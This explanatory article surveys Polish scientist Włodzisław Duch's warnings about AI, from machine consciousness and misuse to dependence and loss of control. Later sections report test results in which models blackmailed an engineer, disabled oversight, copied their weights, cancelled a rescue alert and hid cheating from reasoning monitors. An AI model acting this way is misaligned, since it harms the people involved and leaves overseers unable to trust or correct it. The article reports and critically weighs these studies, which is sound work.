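# Włodzisław Duch's warnings about advanced AI in Polish media

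## Who Włodzisław Duch is and where he speaks about AI

Włodzisław Duch (born 1954) is a Polish physicist and computer scientist at Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń. His field is neuroinformatics, which uses computing to analyse and model the brain. Since the early 1990s he has also worked on neural networks, computing systems loosely modelled on nerve cells that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which runs on a very large neural network. Since then, Polish newspapers, radio stations and video channels have often interviewed Duch about where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading.

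Duch warns about misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example through terrorism, fraud or propaganda. He also warns about dependence, the loss of skill or judgement in people who leave thinking and decisions to machines, and about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop what AI systems do. Most of these warnings concern language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Increasingly, his warnings also concern AI agents, systems built on language models that plan and carry out actions as well as answer questions.

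### From quantum chemistry to artificial minds

Duch trained as a physicist before he worked on AI. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), he finished a master's degree in physics in Toruń in 1977 and a doctorate in quantum chemistry in 1980, then spent two years at the University of Southern California. In 1987 he earned his habilitation, the Polish qualification above the doctorate, in many-body physics. He has held the title of professor in theoretical physics and informatics since 1997.

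Duch's list of his talks, *Conferences and schools*, shows that he spoke mostly about quantum chemistry and the foundations of physics until 1992. In November of that year, he gave a talk in Warsaw on a physicist's view of modelling neural networks. In April 1994, almost thirty years before ChatGPT was released, he gave a talk called "Towards Artificial Minds", and that summer he spoke in Princeton about artificial minds and the mind-body problem.

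Physics also shaped Duch's view of the mind. In the abstract of a September 2025 talk, *From statistical physics to machine intelligence*, he calls attractor networks the best models for linking mental states to the physical properties of the brain. Activity in an attractor network can start from many different points, but it settles into one of a limited number of stable patterns, much as a ball rolls into the nearest hollow. Duch treats a thought as a series of moves between these patterns. On this view, a mind is something a physical network does, and the network need not be made of living cells.

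Duch was president of the European Neural Network Society from 2006 to 2008 and again from 2009 to 2011, and he spent several years as a visiting professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. His company DuchSoft made data-mining software that Fujitsu took over. Since 2013 he has headed the Neurocognitive Laboratory in Toruń. From April 2014 to November 2015 he was a deputy minister in Poland's Ministry of Science and Higher Education, where, according to the Polish Academy of Sciences, he was responsible for science. Duch does not list AI safety among his research fields. He talks about terrorism and runaway machines as a specialist in neural networks and brains who follows other people's work on those dangers.

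### What he means by a conscious machine

In 2019 he still thought it premature to speak of machines with feelings. That May the Polish Press Agency (PAP) interviewed him about neuromorphic systems, chips that copy the way nerve cells send signals without a common clock. In the English version, Science in Poland's *systems modelled on the brain are the future of artificial intelligence*, Duch said the complexity of such systems was approaching that of a chimpanzee's brain, but he called the idea that they could have emotions "too far-reaching". He said machines could read people's emotions and steer a robot or an avatar so that people would see emotion in it. Real emotions would require "an even more advanced model of the internal world", though he thought researchers were on the right track.

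He now thinks language models are meeting that condition. His prediction about hardware has been less accurate, since the language models that impressed him after 2022 run mostly on conventional graphics chips.

In June 2023, Maciej Kawecki's interview series *This is IT* released a conversation with Duch under the title "Artificial intelligence has already gained consciousness. Here is where its limits lie". The title may not be his own wording, and he was more careful the following year. In his May 2024 lecture *Zrozumieć, jak działa mózg* ("Understanding how the brain works"), he put a question mark after the words "conscious intelligent digital beings". By December 2025 he had dropped the question mark. In *Digital Intelligent Conscious Beings* (2025), a talk at a world conference on artificial consciousness, he called consciousness in frontier AI systems, the most advanced ones, "inevitable".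 This is a strong forecast, but it is a weaker claim than the 2023 title's, that AI is already conscious.

How far apart the two are depends on how consciousness is defined. Duch follows the philosopher John Locke, who in 1689 defined it as "the perception of what passes in a Man's own mind". By perception Duch means recognising internal states, in a brain or in a model. The senses act as measuring devices and set off electrical activity in the brain. A person perceives this activity, which the brain interprets as a colour, a pain or a word. Many networks of neurons excite one another and compete, and only the patterns that stand out clearly from the background noise become a thought, a remark or an action.

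Duch's lecture slides for students, *Sztuczna Inteligencja Tendencje 2025* ("Artificial intelligence: trends 2025"), include a Zen story. Two monks argue over whether the wind or the temple flag is moving, and a patriarch tells them that it is their mind that moves. Duch comments that he can be aware only of changes in his own brain, although he relates them to the outside world.

A conscious machine would then need a way to perceive its own states, and those states would have to include a model of the world and of itself. *Digital Intelligent Beings* (2025), a paper Duch presented in Rome that July, cites an experiment with the board game Othello as evidence that networks build such models. Researchers trained a small language model to continue lists of moves with legal ones, without giving it the rules. A second, much simpler network could then work out the position on the board from the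 first network's internal activity alone. By changing that activity, the researchers could also trace which squares had contributed to a predicted move. Duch concludes that the model "perceives what appears in its imagery".

The experiment is good evidence that the network holds a representation of the board and uses it. The last step, from using a representation to perceiving it, is Duch's own, and a sceptic would dispute it.

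Duch tries to keep the definition from being too easy to meet. He tells his students that a loop that checks the state of a computer's register is not perception of what goes on in a mind. "Programs are zombies", he writes, using the philosophers' word for a being that behaves as if it were conscious but experiences nothing. He excludes trained networks from this category because their answers arise by association and no programmer wrote them in advance. But a language model also runs as a program on a processor, so the distinction needs more argument than he gives it there.

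The harder objection is what philosophers call the hard problem, the question of why any physical process should feel like something. Duch asks whether perceiving mental states is enough for experience, and answers that such perception always has a subjective quality. He asserts this more than he argues for it. The position is an old one, as he gave a talk in 1996 entitled "From brain to mind to consciousness - without hard problems". He also shows students a 2023 checklist in which Butlin, Long and colleagues drew possible signs of machine consciousness from six scientific approaches. His view seems closest to the higher-order theories on that list, which tie consciousness to a system monitoring its own perceptions and being able to tell them from noise.

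Some theories tie emotion and consciousness to having a body. Duch argues against them by citing patients with locked-in syndrome, who can barely move yet have strong emotions. In Rome he also cited phantom pain, which people feel in limbs they no longer have. These cases count against the idea that a feeling needs a matching signal from the body at that moment. They are weaker evidence about a network that never had a body, since all these patients' brains developed inside one.

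Duch's weakest evidence comes from chatbots that describe their own inner lives. He quotes at length from a letter generated by Claude 3 Opus, a model from the American company Anthropic, which describes a growing sense of self-awareness after long conversations with a user, Peter Bowden. Yet in the same talks Duch compares language models to the Mirror of Erised in the Harry Potter books, in which people see their deepest desires and learn nothing true. If that comparison is right, a chatbot will probably claim to be conscious when a user hopes it is, whether or not the claim is true. Duch is aware of this difficulty and asks, without answering, whether avatars that talk about their feelings are "just talking or describing their internal states".

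Duch thinks the content of consciousness depends on the kind of information a system receives and on its individual experience, so animals and AI systems with different senses would experience different worlds. He does not claim that a conscious machine would be conscious in the way people are. He admits that there is no universally accepted definition of mind or intelligence. In Nicolaus Copernicus University's *In the World Academy of Artificial Consciousness*, he says that systems capable of self-reflection "are becoming intelligent digital forms of existence", which leaves open how far along they are.

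This view of machine minds leads to some of his warnings. Duch lists an instinct for self-preservation and scheming among the mind-like features of AI agents, along with personality and the understanding of irony. Scheming means that an AI system pursues a goal of its own while hiding this from the people who oversee it. He reasons that a model able to observe its own states may also choose which of them to show. He cites experiments from December 2024 in which models instructed to strongly pursue a goal tried to disable their oversight mechanisms, and he notes that they rarely did so without such an instruction. One can share this worry while rejecting the theory of consciousness, because a system could hide a goal whether or not it feels anything.

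### Where he speaks

Duch has written more than 300 popular articles and won awards for popularising science in 1983 and 1984, so he was well practised at explaining science to the public before the attention that followed ChatGPT. The table lists some of his appearances in Polish media since January 2023, with translated titles.

| Date | Outlet | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Jan 2023 | Nauka w Polsce (PAP's science service) | Artificial intelligence changes everything | AI's effects in general |
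| 4 June 2023 | This is IT | Artificial intelligence has already gained consciousness. Here is where its limits lie | Machine consciousness |
| 20 Aug 2023 | Didaskalia (interview series) | We are at a turning point in human history | AI and the future |
| 22 Aug 2023 | WP Wiadomości (news site) | AI in the hands of terrorists is a nightmare. Prof. Duch: Everything will change | Misuse |
| 14 Sept 2023 | Wyborcza.pl (daily newspaper's site) | AI systems will not turn into the Terminator. They live in other dimensions | Whether AI threatens people |
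| 7 Oct 2024 | Polskie Radio 24 | AI is already everywhere: Prof. Duch appeals to politicians to wake up | Public policy |
| 22 Oct 2024 | Polityka (weekly) | AI ever more real. Is it just starting to feel and think like a human? | Machine minds |
| 8 Feb 2025 | Nowe spojrzenie (video channel) | AI: self-preservation instinct and unconscious thinking | Loss of control |
| 27 May 2025 | Nauka w Polsce | The development of AI threatens us with superficial thinking | Dependence |
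| July 2025 | This is IT | The future of Homo sapiens. The machines are waking up | Machine minds |
| 30 Nov 2025 | RMF FM (radio) | Three years of Chat. A million faces of GPT | ChatGPT's third anniversary |
| Early 2026 | Nauka w Polsce | AI bots are uniting and communicating without people | AI agents |
| Early 2026 | i.pl (news site) | Poland in the age of AI. There is a chance, but the world will not wait | Poland's prospects |

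The two entries from August 2023 come from a single conversation. *Didaskalia* published the long version under a title about a turning point in history. Two days later, the news site WP Wiadomości ran a shortened version with a headline that mentioned terrorists. Three weeks after that, Wyborcza.pl ran a headline saying that the Terminator was not coming. The WP Wiadomości headline concerns people who use AI as a weapon, while the Wyborcza.pl headline concerns machines that turn on people by themselves, so the difference between them doesn't mean that Duch changed his mind within a month.

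### The eight risks he teaches

In the "Tendencje 2025" slides, Duch gives his students a list of eight risks from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The Center drew up the list to describe how advanced AI could become an existential risk, one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. The Center chose and ordered the risks, so the list shows what Duch teaches but not how he would rank them. The short explanations below follow his notes.

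1. Weapons: AI systems could control weapons and turn them on people, including their own operators.
2. Disinformation: people could use AI to spread false or misleading content in order to deceive others and steer their behaviour.
3. Wrongly specified goals: a system could misread an instruction, or cause a catastrophe through the intermediate steps it takes towards a goal.
4. Dependence: people could come to rely completely on machines that look after them, with "GPS for everything".
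5. Entrenched power: a few large companies or other small groups could gain lasting control, and democracy could end.
6. Unexpected goals: systems could develop aims or abilities that nobody foresaw.
7. Deception: systems could deceive people deliberately, as AI has already done in the strategy game Diplomacy.
8. Power-seeking: systems could try to gain advantage and control and to preserve their own importance.

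Duch goes through the list on two consecutive slides, with different notes on each. Under weapons, he cites a June 2023 story about an AI-controlled drone that "killed" its human operator in a simulated US Air Force test. On the first slide he marks the story "fake?". On the second he drops the question mark, but adds that such a thing has now become probable and refers to blackmail and scheming by AI models. His notes on power-seeking differ more. In one version governments and companies seek economic advantage, and in the other the AI itself seeks control. The Center's heading is about the machines, but Duch evidently worries about their owners as well.

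These are two slides out of eighty, and far more of the lecture deals with what AI can do, from predicting the shapes of proteins to writing code. Duch does not oppose the technology. In December 2025 he gave a talk in Warsaw, *Artificial intelligence and the future of science*, that also covered superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual tasks. He asked whether people should be more afraid that AI will turn against them, or that they will turn against AI "and others will enslave us". The second fear, about what happens to those who reject the technology while others adopt it, is not among the Center's eight.

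## Warnings about misuse, manipulation and dependence

In that second fear, the danger comes from other people who use AI while their neighbours refuse it. Duch's warnings about terrorism, disinformation and lazy thinking also concern what people choose to do with the technology, which can cause harm even when it works as its user wants.

### Terrorists

WP Wiadomości published a shortened version of the *Didaskalia* conversation in August 2023 under the headline "AI in the hands of terrorists is a nightmare. Prof. Duch: Everything will change". The headline attributes only the second sentence to Duch, but "nightmare" may also be his word, since Polish headlines often mix quotation with paraphrase. He probably talked about terrorism, but the headline is poor evidence that he ranked it above other dangers, since the title of the full conversation did not mention it. The host, Patrycjusz Wyżga,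 invited Duch again in November 2026 and, in WP Tech's *AI poza granicami ludzkiego umysłu* (2026), announced a debate about whether scientific discovery now belongs to people or to code.

The general argument about terrorism is that a violent group is limited by its members' knowledge and by how many people it can trust. An AI system that explains, plans and writes software could supply some of the expertise the group lacks, without it having to recruit anyone.

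Duch (2024) described such abilities, though with ordinary users in mind, in *Jak w inteligentny sposób wykorzystać sztuczną inteligencję?* ("How to use artificial intelligence intelligently?"), a lecture at Gdańsk University of Technology. He wrote on his slides that the language model GPT-4, given a mission, will invent its own prompts and create many agents that criticise and correct one another. He promised "any software" to people who could describe it in general terms. This overstated what agents could do in 2024, when they often failed at long tasks, but it fits the agents of 2026 much better. These abilities don't depend on the user having good intentions. An attacker would still need materials, money and practice, which a chatbot can't provide, so the extra danger depends on how often a lack of knowledge is what stops such groups.

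On the same slides, Duch names methods for adapting AI systems to people, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it further. Developers use such methods to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. Duch does not present them as a defence against terrorists, and they would be an incomplete one, as another part of the lecture shows. There he showed a list of 129 models, 39 of them open, meaning that anyone can download and run them. He recommends open models because users can retrain them for their own purposes at modest cost. A user with bad intentions can also retrain an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and no company can close that user's account.

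### Errors, lies and persuasion

In February 2025 Duch appeared at a municipal cultural centre under the title "AI deceives people and hallucinates about religion", according to Nicolaus Copernicus University's list of his publications and interviews. The title refers to two problems with different causes. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model produces as fluently as a true one, without anybody intending it. Deception requires a deceiver who knows the truth, usually a person, although the list of eight risks that Duch teaches also includes deception by AI systems themselves.

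Duch explains the errors by saying that training gives a model an inexact long-term memory. A simple fact can be looked up in a single source, but a complicated question requires linking information from many sources, checking the links and drawing a conclusion. In 2024 he thought that ChatGPT relied on association alone.

Duch's remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question, so the model does not have to answer from memory. Users can do something similar by loading their own documents, such as the many volumes of case files Duch mentions. This works well where the record is clear, but it would help less with religion, where the documents themselves disagree.

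Models have improved greatly since then, and their mistakes have become harder to predict. WP Tech noted in November 2026 that the models helping to solve old mathematical puzzles can still fail at trivial logic problems. A user who has seen a model solve a very hard problem has little reason to expect it to fail at an easy one.

A false answer also does more damage when it is convincing, and it can convince without anyone lying. In Polskie Radio's *Polish AI expert warns chatbots are built to persuade* (2025), Przemysław Biecek, who directs the Centre for Credible AI at the Warsaw University of Technology, warns that language models can "hack" human thinking to persuade people, and that their design makes answers appear correct.

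One of Duch's own examples shows how a user's request can lead an AI tool to strengthen an opinion while appearing to test it, though he used the example to demonstrate what agents could do. He asked AgentGPT, an early agent program, to justify the idea that people learn about the world by reading, against theories that understanding requires a body. The program produced a plan to gather supporting evidence and compile a report of arguments in the idea's favour, with a comparison with the rival theories. Duch already held this view, and a user who asked for the opposite case would presumably have received that instead.

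People and organisations that set out to deceive can use AI to produce believable material cheaply. After OpenAI presented Sora, a system that makes realistic video from a written description, in February 2024, Duch asked in Gdańsk, "See and believe?" He answered that people must go back to proven sources of information. He also expected dubbing in any language with realistic copies of actors' voices. Such deception harms viewers who take the recording as proof and anyone whose face or voice the forger copies.

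Manipulation need not involve false statements. Duch's 2025 interview with Katarzyna Michałowska for Gdańsk University of Technology's magazine was titled "Slaves to algorithms, or ethics in the era of AI". He had put the idea more mildly on the closing slide of his 2024 lecture, writing that people should use what AI offers but "not let ourselves be used". Social media companies already use algorithms to choose which posts each person sees. A company with a generative model can also have posts written for one reader.

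Duch's lecture describes two abilities that such a system would need, though he lists them as achievements. He writes that since 2021 AI has recognised personality traits and sexual, political and religious preferences from photographs better than people do, although people are bad at this. He also cites a 2023 comparison by Ayers and colleagues in which raters found chatbots' replies to patients' questions better and more empathetic than most doctors' replies. This is good for patients, but a fraudster or a propagandist could combine the same empathetic tone with a guess at what the listener already believes. In December 2025 Jagiellonian University's magazine published a piece with Duch about what the social media of the future will look like.

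Duch's most detailed work on false belief, *Memetics and Neural Models of Conspiracy Theories* (2021), predates ChatGPT and concerns brains. It uses simulated neural networks to study how a distorted belief might form. Strong emotion makes a brain learn quickly for a short time. The simulations suggest that if this openness then drops sharply, the network settles into a few very wide attractors, stable patterns of activity that largely unrelated inputs can trigger. A person in this state would connect almost any news to the same conspiracy. Because the result comes from simple models and not from observing believers, it shows only a possible mechanism. If this mechanism is right, a correction that arrives a week after a frightening fake is probably too late, and people would need to follow Duch's advice about proven sources before they encounter the fake.

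### A test from October 2026

A recent case gives some idea of how much AI adds to propaganda. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, which The Record described in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (October 2026). By OpenAI's account, the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. They also used AI to write social media comments, which seem to have attracted little attention.

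Duch's warning holds, but ChatGPT was only one part of these campaigns. It helped to forge the documents, while the Russian campaign also had a research centre behind it and the Iranian articles had bylines and outlets. The AI-written comments seem to have achieved little by themselves. OpenAI's account doesn't show how the campaigns would have gone without ChatGPT, and the company sees only what people do with its own products.

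The case raises more doubt about Duch's remedy than about his warning. He advises people to return to proven sources, but these operators exploited that habit. A reader who trusts named journalists and research institutes over anonymous comments would have ignored the Iranian comments but might still have believed the articles. Readers would also need to check who is behind the institute, and few have time for that. Editors are better placed to do it, since an invented journalist has to get past one of them before reaching readers.

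### Superficial thinking

Dependence harms the user, often without anyone intending it. Duch raised the subject in a lecture in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Anna Mikołajczyk-Kłębek reported in *Professor Wlodzislaw Duch artificial intelligence changes everything* that he said people were moving from animal life to a virtual world of their own making. "We are not getting smarter", he added. In May 2025, a Nauka w Polsce headline attributed to him the sharper warning that the development of AI threatens people with superficial thinking.

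In the Gdańsk lecture, Duch gives a reason for this fear. He writes that everyone now has access to all of humanity's knowledge, but people must learn to use it and judge it critically, or they will become automata. Remembering and associating are not enough, and people have to learn to think. He thought ChatGPT was also working by association. Together, these remarks describe a person who, like an early chatbot, gives plausible answers quickly but cannot check them.

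Some experimental evidence is consistent with this concern. In *The Price of Convenience and Cognitive Debt*, a comment from the University of Łódź, Jacek Karaś (2025) cited Massachusetts Institute of Technology research linking intensive use of tools like ChatGPT to lower engagement, weaker memory and poorer writing. For that research, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool, and recorded their brains' electrical activity. Connections between brain regions were weakest in the ChatGPT group. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in that group could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

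The study came out in June 2025, a few weeks after the Nauka w Polsce interview, so Duch's warning did not rest on it. It also supports the warning less than it may seem to, because a brain should work less hard when the task is easier, and a few essays per person cannot show what years of reliance do. The most useful result for Duch's case comes from a fourth session, in which 18 of the participants swapped conditions. Those who first wrote unaided and then used ChatGPT remembered more than those who started with ChatGPT and then wrote unaided. This suggests that the order matters, but the group was too small to be sure. Science in Poland has also reported on a study that attributed weaker independent thinking among students to misuse of generative AI, which does not rule out good use.

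Duch does not advise people against using AI. "We need AI in education!" he wrote in 2024, and in August 2025 the news site Gazeta.pl ran a piece with him called "How to use AI". In Gdańsk he advised people to know what is worth asking, to understand the answers and to tell opinions from facts. He also wanted schools to teach concentration. One of his slides shows what he considers good use, a long prompt that has a language model coach a group of pupils starting a project, keeping them on task while they make the decisions. The model must ask one question at a time, about the project's goals, each member's role and how they will treat one another, and wait for the pupils' reply before going on. At the end it arranges their answers in a table.

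*Sztuczna inteligencja w polskiej szkole* (2025), a white paper on AI in Polish schools whose authors include Brzózka-Złotnicka and Duch, appeared in the same month as the Nauka w Polsce interview. Schools are a sensible place to start because children have the most to lose from skipping the stage at which they learn to think unaided. An adult who already writes well can rely on AI and still notice when the result is bad.

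But Duch's remedy has a difficulty he does not address in the lecture. He predicted that within a few years AI systems would be more intelligent than their users in many respects, "first advising, and finally replacing people". Critical judgement works best when the judge knows about as much as the adviser. Someone who can't follow the reasoning can only decide whether to trust it, and every good answer makes trust easier. Duch himself sometimes encouraged that trust. In the same talk he said that ChatPDF, a program for questioning documents, would learn all the regulations and answer any legal question precisely, which would have given a lawyer who believed him little reason to check its answers.

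## Warnings about loss of control, and how they changed after 2023

Loss of control, in which people try to correct or stop an AI system and fail, is worse than overdependence, because people who depend too heavily on a system can still decide to stop using it. In September 2023 the daily Gazeta Wyborcza ran two pieces with Duch that sounded reassuring about this risk. The first, an interview by Irena Cieślińska and Piotr Cieśliński, appeared on its website on 14 September under the headline "Prof. Duch: AI systems will not turn into the Terminator. They live in other dimensions". "The Terminator is no threat to us" followed two days later. But in early 2026 a Nauka w Polsce headline attributed to Duch the statement that AI bots were uniting and communicating without people.

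Duch's lectures suggest a smaller change in his views than the headlines from the same period, in which he moved from calm to alarm in about two and a half years.

### What "other dimensions" rules out

The phrase fits Duch's general view of minds, in which a system's inner world depends on the information it receives. Animals live among food, rivals and predators and fight over territory and mates, while a language model receives mostly text. In December 2025 Duch showed a Warsaw audience an experiment that illustrates the difference. Stefan Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran agents built on six frontier models without giving them a task. Some began long projects, some examined their own thinking, and some invented metaphors for their own nature. One agent described its world as information.

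The reassuring argument is probably that people and animals fight mostly over things that living bodies need, so AI systems, which have no such bodies, have no motive to hunt people down like the robot in the films. This is a reconstruction from Duch's other work, and he may have put it differently to the newspaper.

Electricity is one physical need that AI systems do share with people. Duch thinks energy may soon stop being a problem. He points to chips that compute with light, and to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of running language models falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Duch (2026) added in *AI in Science, Medicine and Society* that his phone can translate 13 languages on one watt, while his brain needs 20. But cheaper computing has so far led companies to buy more of it.

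The argument also leaves out conflict that doesn't arise from shared needs. Even a system living in other dimensions could clash with people if it had a task and they might interrupt it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes this point about a robot told to bring coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Duch himself accepts the possibility in his 2025 slides for students, writing that models may decide that people stand in the way of their goal.

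Duch's reassurance covers armed robots, but not machines that resist being switched off, which he warned about next. That warning is closer to the films than the headlines suggest. In *Terminator 2*, the military computer Skynet attacks people after its operators try to switch it off.

### Self-preservation and hidden thoughts

As late as May 2024, Duch's Gdańsk lecture had no slide devoted to loss of control. Under the heading "Autonomous AI is coming", he described agents that pursue a goal with as little human help as possible and presented them as an opportunity. He thought people were still slightly better than AI at planning, mathematics and complex problems, and wondered whether that would last another year or two.

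On 23 December 2024 the business daily Puls Biznesu published Duch's "The awakening of artificial intelligence" among its forecasts for 2025. That title could refer to new abilities or new dangers. His February 2025 recording for the channel Nowe spojrzenie had a more specific title, "AI: self-preservation instinct and unconscious thinking". His 2025 lecture for students has a slide on each of these two topics, so the slides are a good guide to the evidence behind the recording's title.

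Duch relies on two papers from December 2024 for his claims about self-preservation in AI. In one, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan and colleagues gave agents the tools to operate a computer and told them to replicate themselves. Agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in 50% of trials, and those running on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in 90%. Duch writes that self-replication requires a system to perceive itself and be aware of its situation, and that systems which avoid shutdown by copying themselves could lead to an uncontrolled population of AIs.

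The experiment is evidence that the models can copy themselves, but hardly evidence of an instinct, since the researchers asked them to do it. Both models were also open, so an agent could reach and copy their files. The most capable models run on their owners' servers, and an agent would first have to get the files off those servers.

The other paper, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, comes closer to what Duch fears. Meinke and colleagues gave models a goal and placed them in simulated workplaces, where the models came across documents showing, for example, that their developers planned to replace them. Some models slipped subtle errors into their work, and others tried to copy what they took to be their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, to another server. Duch notes that OpenAI's o1 kept up such behaviour through more than 85% of follow-up questions.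 That figure covers only cases where o1 had already started deceiving. According to OpenAI's report on o1, the model tried to disable its oversight in 5% of the relevant runs and to copy its weights in 2%.

In these tests, the models mostly protected a goal that the researchers had told them to pursue, and staying switched on was a means to it. "Instinct" is a misleading word for this, because an animal fears death whatever goal it is pursuing, and Duch's evidence better supports an explanation based on the assigned goal. The difference matters for safety, because developers could reduce goal-driven behaviour by changing how models treat their goals, while a true instinct would persist under any goal.

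His point about unconscious thinking is stronger. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of trouble. Duch cites a March 2025 study in which Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing down its plans to cheat. The model mostly went on cheating but stopped mentioning it. He also cites Coconut, a method from December 2024 that lets a model reason in internal numerical states instead of words.

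Duch compares this to a psychological theory that people solve complex problems better when they are not deliberating on them. Attempts to replicate that effect have mostly failed, but the safety problem does not depend on it. If a model reasons without producing text, an overseer must judge it by its actions or learn to interpret the network's internal activity.

Judging a model by its actions has its own difficulty, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Elsewhere in the same lecture, Duch describes a test in which an irrelevant sentence about pizza toppings was hidden in a long collection of documents and Claude 3 Opus was asked to find it. The model found the sentence and added that somebody might have put it there to check whether it was paying attention. Duch presents this as a sign of self-awareness.

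### The drone that never killed its operator

Duch's assessment of one of his examples changed. On two slides in the student lecture, he mentions the US Air Force drone that "killed" its operator in a simulation. He comments "fake?" on one slide and describes the story on the other as a fake that has since become probable.

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the story at a conference in London in May 2023. In his account, a simulated drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had the final say over each strike. The drone got no points when the operator vetoed a strike, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to send it orders. The story spread around the world at the start of June, and Duch links to the report in Vice. Hamilton then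 said that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. He said the Air Force had never run such a simulation, although he considered the outcome plausible.

On the slide with the question mark, Duch also notes that Ilya Sutskever, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, had left the company, so he must have edited it in or after May 2024. On the other slide, he mentions blackmail and scheming by AI models, which drew wide attention between December 2024 and mid-2025. He probably revised that slide later, but this is an inference because both slides are in the same file.

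Duch gives no source for the blackmail. He most likely means Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025. The model played an assistant at an invented company and learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In 84% of runs it threatened to reveal the affair. The testers had deliberately left it few options besides blackmail and accepting replacement. On the slide that mentions blackmail, Duch also calls Claude "a safe model" with built-in moral principles, without commenting on the contrast.

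A closer parallel to the drone came a month later, though Duch does not cite it. *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a test scenario in which an executive who planned to replace an AI system was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen. The system could cancel the alert that would bring help, and most of the models tested cancelled it in at least some runs. The researchers called the set-up extremely contrived.

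Duch therefore became surer that the story was false and more worried that something like it could happen. That is a reasonable response to the evidence, but the Polish word he uses, *prawdopodobne*, can mean "probable" or merely "plausible". The experiments support "plausible" because they show that some models will harm a person who blocks their goal if researchers build a situation that encourages it. They provide little evidence about how often such situations arise, or about drones, whose control software may have nothing in common with a chatbot.

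### Bots that talk to one another

The early 2026 interview with Nauka w Polsce appeared under the headline "AI bots are uniting and communicating without people". The headline was most likely prompted by Moltbook, an online forum where only AI agents can post and people can watch, which Fortune (2026) compared to Reddit. Moltbook caused alarm in early February, after some agents seemed to discuss encrypted channels that people could not follow. Elon Musk spoke of "the very early stages of the singularity", meaning the point at which AI progress escapes human control. The timing and wording fit, but the headline does not name Moltbook, and Duch was already collecting examples of agents forming groups before the forum existed.

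In a 2024 simulation by Takata and colleagues, ten agents moved about a grid and exchanged messages. The agents began alike but developed different personalities and shared habits. They also invented things that were not there. One group talked about a cave and a hill, another about treasure and trees, and Duch notes that hashtags in their messages kept these inventions in circulation. The agents had formed communities around shared errors without being told to.

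On Moltbook it is harder to know what the agents did on their own. The German broadcaster DW explained that a person must first install an AI assistant and send it instructions for joining. The assistant can then post directly, but its owner can still ask it for a particular post. Owners also write a file that describes how their agent should behave. Pursuit's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI*, a commentary from the University of Melbourne, suggests that substantial human intervention probably lay behind a religion that the bots appeared to have founded. The agents can therefore post "without people", but it is doubtful that the content came about without them.

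The simulation by Takata and colleagues is cleaner evidence, because it had no owners steering individual agents. It supports the more modest part of Duch's warning, that contact between agents can spread errors and habits without a person asking for it. Testing each agent separately is therefore not enough. The word "uniting" suggests more than that, since agents can share an invented cave without having a common plan or a secret language. Human involvement does not make a network like Moltbook harmless, because one owner's badly instructed agent could influence agents whose owners did not want this.

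In December 2025 Duch presented aiXiv, a platform on which AI agents submit research papers, other agents review them and a vote among models decides what to publish. He described it as a way to improve research quickly. But if agents can pick up one another's errors, having them review one another's papers is a weak safeguard.

### Superintelligence, timing and existential risk

Duch's case for superintelligence starts from board games. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. Duch notes that KataGo, a later program that also trains on its own games, has a rating above 6,000, while the best human players reach about 3,860. He concludes that human knowledge only gets in the way, and asks whether the same can happen in other fields. Developers already use a similar method for mathematics and programming, where software can check answers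 and reward the model for correct ones.

He then turns to systems that improve AI itself. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, tests the new versions and builds on the promising ones. Another is ASI-Arch, which ran 1,773 experiments and found 106 new designs for one type of language-model architecture. Duch repeats its developers' description of it as the first demonstration of superintelligence for AI research, but this description is too generous because the system searched only one narrow area of design.

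The comparison with Go is also limited because a program can check who won a game or whether a proof holds, but not whether people would be glad of an outcome. Training on checkable answers may therefore make systems better at reaching goals without making them better at choosing goals that people find acceptable. In the student lecture, Duch writes that controlling AI systems much smarter than people "requires new ideas", but he does not propose any there.

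Duch is vague about timing, apart from remarking that AI will surpass its users in many respects "within a few years". He cites measurements by the evaluation group METR, which rates agents by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. He gives a range for GPT-5, released in August 2025, that starts at two and a quarter hours, and notes that the length had been doubling in less than seven months. He concludes that agents should handle many tasks of days or weeks in less than a decade, but his own figures imply a much earlier date. Starting from two and a quarter hours and doubling every seven months, agents would reach tasks that take a 40-hour working week in early 2028, after a little over four doublings. METR's measure counts tasks that an agent completes about half the time, so reliable work would come later.

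Duch tells his students that AI can create catastrophic and existential threats in many ways, and refers them to a 2023 essay by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio on how AI systems could go rogue. But he gives no probability or date for such a catastrophe in his lectures. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whom Duch quotes on digital beings, estimated in December 2024 that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity within thirty years.

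Duch declines to say how likely loss of control is, which is defensible because there are no past cases to count. But this makes his warnings harder to use, since a listener cannot tell whether he considers it as likely as a house fire or as a large asteroid impact.

### A change of view or of emphasis

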